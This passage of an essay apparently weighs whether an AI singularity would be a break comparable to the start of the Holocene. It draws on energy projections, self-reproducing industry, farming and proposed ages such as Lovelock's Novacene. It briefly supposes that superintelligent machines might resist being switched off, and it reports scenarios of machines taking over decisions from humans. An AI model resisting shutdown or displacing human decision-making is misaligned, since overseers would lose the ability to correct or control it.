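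Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's limit of prediction have no counterpart to the Greenland boundary, because neither definition requires anything to change in the ground. Kurzweil's and Hanson's singularities involve enormous amounts of hardware or production and could leave a layer, though in the deep sea it would merge with that of the twentieth century. The Holocene is young enough for its yearly layers to survive, an advantage unrelated to its importance. Geologists 10,000 years from now could also use yearly layers, in lakes like Crawford Lake, to date an AI boundary very closely if AI had left a trace there.

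### Eight or nine doublings

Energy use is a reasonable measure of how far machines could change the state of the planet, since mining, building and manufacturing all depend on it. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. People use energy of all kinds at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, about 360 times as much. Data centres would have to double their consumption between eight and nine times to match that.

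The calculation is rough because much of what data centres do is not AI, and power stations that burn fuel use two or three units of energy from fuel to produce each unit of electricity. Counting that fuel would reduce the number of doublings by a little over one.

The agency projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Their use would just under double in five years, reaching about 3 per cent of the world's electricity demand. The forecast hardly changed in a year, as *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, gave 945 terawatt-hours. The table extends the projected growth rate beyond 2030 and compares it with a doubling every three months, the slower of the two rates that Hanson's extrapolation gives for the next growth mode.

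| Benchmark | Average power | Doublings from 2025 | Years at the projected pace | Years at one doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human brains | 0.16 TW | 1.6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| All human energy use | 20 TW | 8.5 | 44 | 2.1 |
| Photosynthesis | 130 TW | 11.2 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1,200 TW | 14.4 | 74 | 3.6 |

The figure for photosynthesis is the rate at which plants, algae and microbes store the Sun's energy as living matter. People already use energy at about a sixth of that rate. If data centres drew 130 terawatts, they would use energy as fast as photosynthesis stores it, and it would be fair to call that a new state of the planet. The fourth column is not a forecast, however. The agency reports shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, which make faster growth before 2030 less likely.

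The first row shows why intelligence can grow without a proportional rise in energy use. In Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016), the philosopher Huw Price compares the brain's power supply to a 20-watt light bulb. At 20 watts each, the brains of 8.2 billion people use about 164 gigawatts, three times what data centres drew in 2025 and less than 1 per cent of human energy use. Machines as efficient as brains could therefore outnumber people ten to one and still need less than a tenth of the energy people use now. The agency reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Good's explosion, in the software-only form that Davidson and Houlden studied, could happen without any new power stations.

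An ordinary AI boom would not change the planet much either. The agency estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, and that known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption if firms adopted them widely. It expects the emissions associated with data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. If half of that stayed in the air each year, it would take more than 3,000 years at that rate to raise carbon dioxide by 75 parts per million, the rise between the coldest part of the ice age and the early Holocene.

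Self-reproducing industry could be different. In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that builds copies of itself. A complete system of mines, factories and power plants that needed no human labour could in principle grow exponentially, as bacteria do. A solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If machines used half of their solar power to make more panels, their power supply would double about every 17 months and rise from 55 gigawatts to 20 terawatts in about twelve years. This estimate leaves out the energy needed for the mines, chips and robots, so the whole system would grow more slowly. Nobody has built such a system, and people still work at nearly every stage of making chips and panels.

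Hanson's growth mode would reach the planet's limits sooner, because it starts from the whole economy. World output that doubled every three months would double ten times in two and a half years. If energy use rose by only half with each doubling, it would still end up 58 times higher, at about 1,150 terawatts. Nuclear reactors supplying that much would heat the Earth's surface about as strongly as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750. Solar farms, which average about ten watts per square metre, would have to cover more than three-quarters of the land, whereas the ice sheets of the last ice age covered about a quarter at their greatest extent. Unless most industry moved into space or produced far more from each unit of energy, such growth would either stop within about three years or change the planet at least as much as the end of the ice age did. Roodman's curve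 for world output would meet the same limits before it reached infinity.

Kurzweil's figures lead to a similar result. He expects that by the mid-2040s, the computers built each year will together perform about 10³⁵ calculations per second. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit set by physics. If each calculation erased a single bit, those computers would draw nearly 300 terawatts, more than twice the power of photosynthesis. Ordinary computers would draw more, because each calculation erases many bits. Reversible computers, which erase almost nothing, could in principle avoid this limit, but they are still experimental. Taken literally, Kurzweil's date therefore requires either a new kind of computer or enough power use to put the planet in a new state.

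### Farming as the measure of human life

The warming at the start of the Holocene mattered to most people's descendants mainly because farming followed it. Farming took thousands of years to develop and spread, and AI is already moving far faster. According to the IEA, the major providers of AI models reported three times as many active users in 2025 as a year earlier. But using a chatbot is more like planting the first few seeds than living on a harvest. A fair comparison would use the time it takes until people cannot do without AI, which has not happened yet.

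Farming had still not reached most of Australia after 10,000 years, while a new AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. But current AI affects a narrower range of activities than farming did. A farming family reorganised its food, housing, property and children's labour around the crop, whereas AI has changed office work far more than manual work. A singularity as Hanson defines it would affect everyone who earns a wage. As Kurzweil defines it, a singularity would also change the human body. Farming did this too, though far more slowly. The ability of many adults to digest milk, for example, spread over thousands of years among peoples who kept cattle.

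At first, people in some places could give up farming. The archaeobotanists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in much of Britain largely gave up cereals about 5,300 years ago and lived on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts for well over a thousand years. This was possible because their population had probably fallen. Once farming had raised the world's population from a few million to hundreds of millions, wild food could not have fed everybody. Many early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the foragers before them, so farming lasted even though it had not made each person's life better.

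If the world switched off its AI systems today, it would lose money and convenience but could still feed itself. That would no longer be true if machines ran the farms, the power grid and the supply of medicines, and the people who used to do this work had retired without successors. The economy Hanson describes would pass that point within a few doublings. Unlike crops, the machines in Good's or Vinge's version might also resist being switched off.

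Farming spread through small choices by many households, without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. Larger farming populations outcompeted neighbours who did not follow. With AI, a few companies and governments knowingly make many of the important choices. According to the IEA, the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. Deliberate choices by a small number of organisations make this change easier to steer than the change to farming was, at least in principle, although competition between the companies may lead to outcomes that none of them would choose alone.

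A singularity would differ most from the start of the Holocene if people stopped making the decisions at all. Farming replaced one human way of life with another, and people remained the only animals able to plan a civilisation. If superhuman minds drove events, as Vinge expected, his own comparison with the rise of humanity would fit better. This would be a greater break in human life than anything in the Holocene, and it could happen without measurably changing sediments or the atmosphere. The evidence for it is also the weakest, because it consists of arguments about machines that do not yet exist.

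### The Novacene and other proposed ages

Several writers have nevertheless claimed a break at least as large as the start of an epoch. One was James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In a 2019 book, he announced a new age, the Novacene, in which "cyborgs", by which he meant AI systems rather than people with implants, take over from humans. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from the book, he predicts that these beings will design and build themselves and will soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He expects them to preserve organic life, at least at first, because they will need it to keep the Earth cool as the Sun grows hotter, so people could enjoy a "peaceful retirement".

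Lovelock's mechanism adds natural selection to Good's intelligence explosion. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* explains that he saw the Novacene as the next step in evolution because cyborgs can reproduce and evolve. He offers no measurement of either ability, and his main evidence is speed. He reckons that a single cell responds to light in about a second and that a cyborg might do so in a femtosecond. He calls this a million million times faster, but the difference would be a thousand times larger than that. Faster sensors would not enable a machine to build its own successors.

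Lovelock's case for peace depends on the machines needing living things to cool the planet. That may hold for a while, but a civilisation millions of times more intelligent than people might find another way to stay cool, such as a sunshade in space. He also argues that people must be the first intelligent species, because electronic life created by an earlier civilisation would have filled the universe by now. But such life would also be absent if many civilisations had arisen and none had managed to create it.

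Price's term "Machinocene" ends like the name of a geological epoch, but his claim is more modest. In the Aeon essay he reports that most AI specialists think human-level machines are more likely than not within this century. He argues that such machines might go far beyond human intelligence, since the birth canal would not limit their size as it limits the size of human brains. This is a reason to expect superhuman intelligence to be possible, but it doesn't show how such intelligence would change the Earth. The survey of specialists is also evidence only of what they expect.

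The planetary scientist David Grinspoon suggested in 2016 that a new eon might be possible, the Sapezoic, which could last for hundreds of millions of years. An eon is much larger than an epoch such as the Holocene, and geologists divide the Earth's whole history into only four. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, note that earlier eon boundaries can be seen as changes in the relationship between life and the rest of the planet. At one of them, microbes became a dominant influence on the atmosphere and oceans. On this view, a new eon would begin when a civilisation managed itself and its planet deliberately, and wisely enough to keep both going.

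Frank, Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on the scale of a planet and affects how the planet's systems work. By that standard, they rank the present Earth below the Earth before humans. Living things had created feedbacks that kept conditions fairly stable, whereas industry is unintentionally pushing the climate out of its Holocene range. They call the present state an "immature technosphere". A mature one would keep its effects within limits the planet could sustain.

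They express the difference as a ratio, which comes from a simplified model that Frank and others published in 2021:

γ = SPN/(BΔT)

S measures how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is each person's emissions, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the warming that civilisation can tolerate. The ratio γ is the time the population takes to grow, 1/B, divided by the time a population of size N takes to warm the planet by ΔT, which is ΔT/(SPN). If these times are 50 and 25 years, γ is 2. When γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than the planet's own processes do, and in one run of the model the population falls by half within three centuries.

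The ratio contains no term for AI, and Frank and colleagues mention AI only as something that might help a civilisation respond to its own effects. According to the University of Rochester, they call their paper a "thought experiment". Their best example of planetary intelligence is the agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Grinspoon's eon would start with restraint, so it is nearly the opposite of a runaway singularity. An economy that doubled every few months would move the planet further from that eon.

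The geologist Peter Haff's idea of the technosphere bears most directly on who decides. The technosphere is the worldwide network of transport, communication, government and other systems that consume energy to keep running. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, argued that it follows a partly independent course, which he summarised in six rules. The "rule of impotence" is that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. If Haff is right, people began to lose control of technology long before anyone built a superintelligence.

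The rule plausibly describes most people, since a commuter cannot reroute a motorway, but the ozone agreement shows that governments can change a worldwide industry. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible futures, observes that nobody plans the technosphere's development as a whole. That does not show that nobody could. The scholar Bruce Clarke makes a sharper objection on the website Gaian Systems. He argues that Haff never shows that the technosphere is autonomous, in the sense of having its own boundary and keeping itself going as a living cell does. Clarke therefore holds people responsible for where it goes next.

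Clarke's objection could become a test of how far AI has changed the technosphere, which currently depends on people to drive its lorries, repair its cables and pay its bills. Machines that did all this and built their own replacements would have the independence that Haff described too early. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* lists five possible relationships between technology and life, from complete identity to having nothing in common, and places the present Earth in between, with some elements shared. Self-reproducing industry that needed neither people nor crops would approach complete separation. That would be a change of state that an observer could recognise without measuring intelligence.

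According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), Haff argued that the technosphere must solve its waste problem before it can establish itself as a geological layer. By "layer" he means a lasting part of the living planet, like its forests and oceans. Schmidt and Frank, who expect a cleaner civilisation to leave a smaller trace, mean a deposit. Both can be right, because a technosphere that recycled everything might last for millions of years and leave almost nothing for geologists to find.

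### Old trends and slow changes

A sceptic can argue against all these proposals that AI continues a change already under way. The world uses about six times as much energy as in 1950 and about thirty times as much as in 1800. Frank and colleagues report that people have altered more than half of the Earth's land and release more than five times as much phosphorus as natural processes do. If data centres' energy use doubled the projected eight or nine times while all other use stayed constant, total human energy use would only double. On this view, AI is one more machine in a process that began with steam or with the growth of the 1950s, and that process should be called the Anthropocene, if it needs a name.

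This objection is right so far about changes to the ground and the planet. It would fail if self-reproducing industry or the kind of growth Hanson describes arrived, because either would push energy use far outside the range of the past two centuries. The objection is weaker when applied to human life. Steam engines and tractors replaced muscles but left people to decide how to use them, so machines that took over those decisions would depart from that trend.

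Supporters of "Big History", which treats the history of the universe and of humanity as one story, usually count eight major thresholds. Farming is the seventh and the modern industrial world is the eighth. Korotayev observes that if the singularity happened as Kurzweil predicts, it would give the ninth threshold a rather exact date, about 2045, and so belong in the same class as farming. He himself thinks the pace of change is more likely to slow down from about now. In that case, the present would be the period of fastest change in an older trend rather than the start of a new one.

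The Holocene is classed as an epoch even though it is only the latest of many warm intervals. Its start is dated by a sharp signal in Greenland's ice, although the change took thousands of years elsewhere. A singularity could therefore be comparable even if it transformed software companies in five years and hospitals in fifty, as long as something abrupt happened along the way and people agreed to use it as the marker.

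The reply shows only that a date is possible. Geologists could choose the level in Greenland because they found signs of the same shift far away, but nobody has yet shown a comparable worldwide signal for AI. The change would also have to last, unlike Greenland's sudden warming 14,700 years ago.
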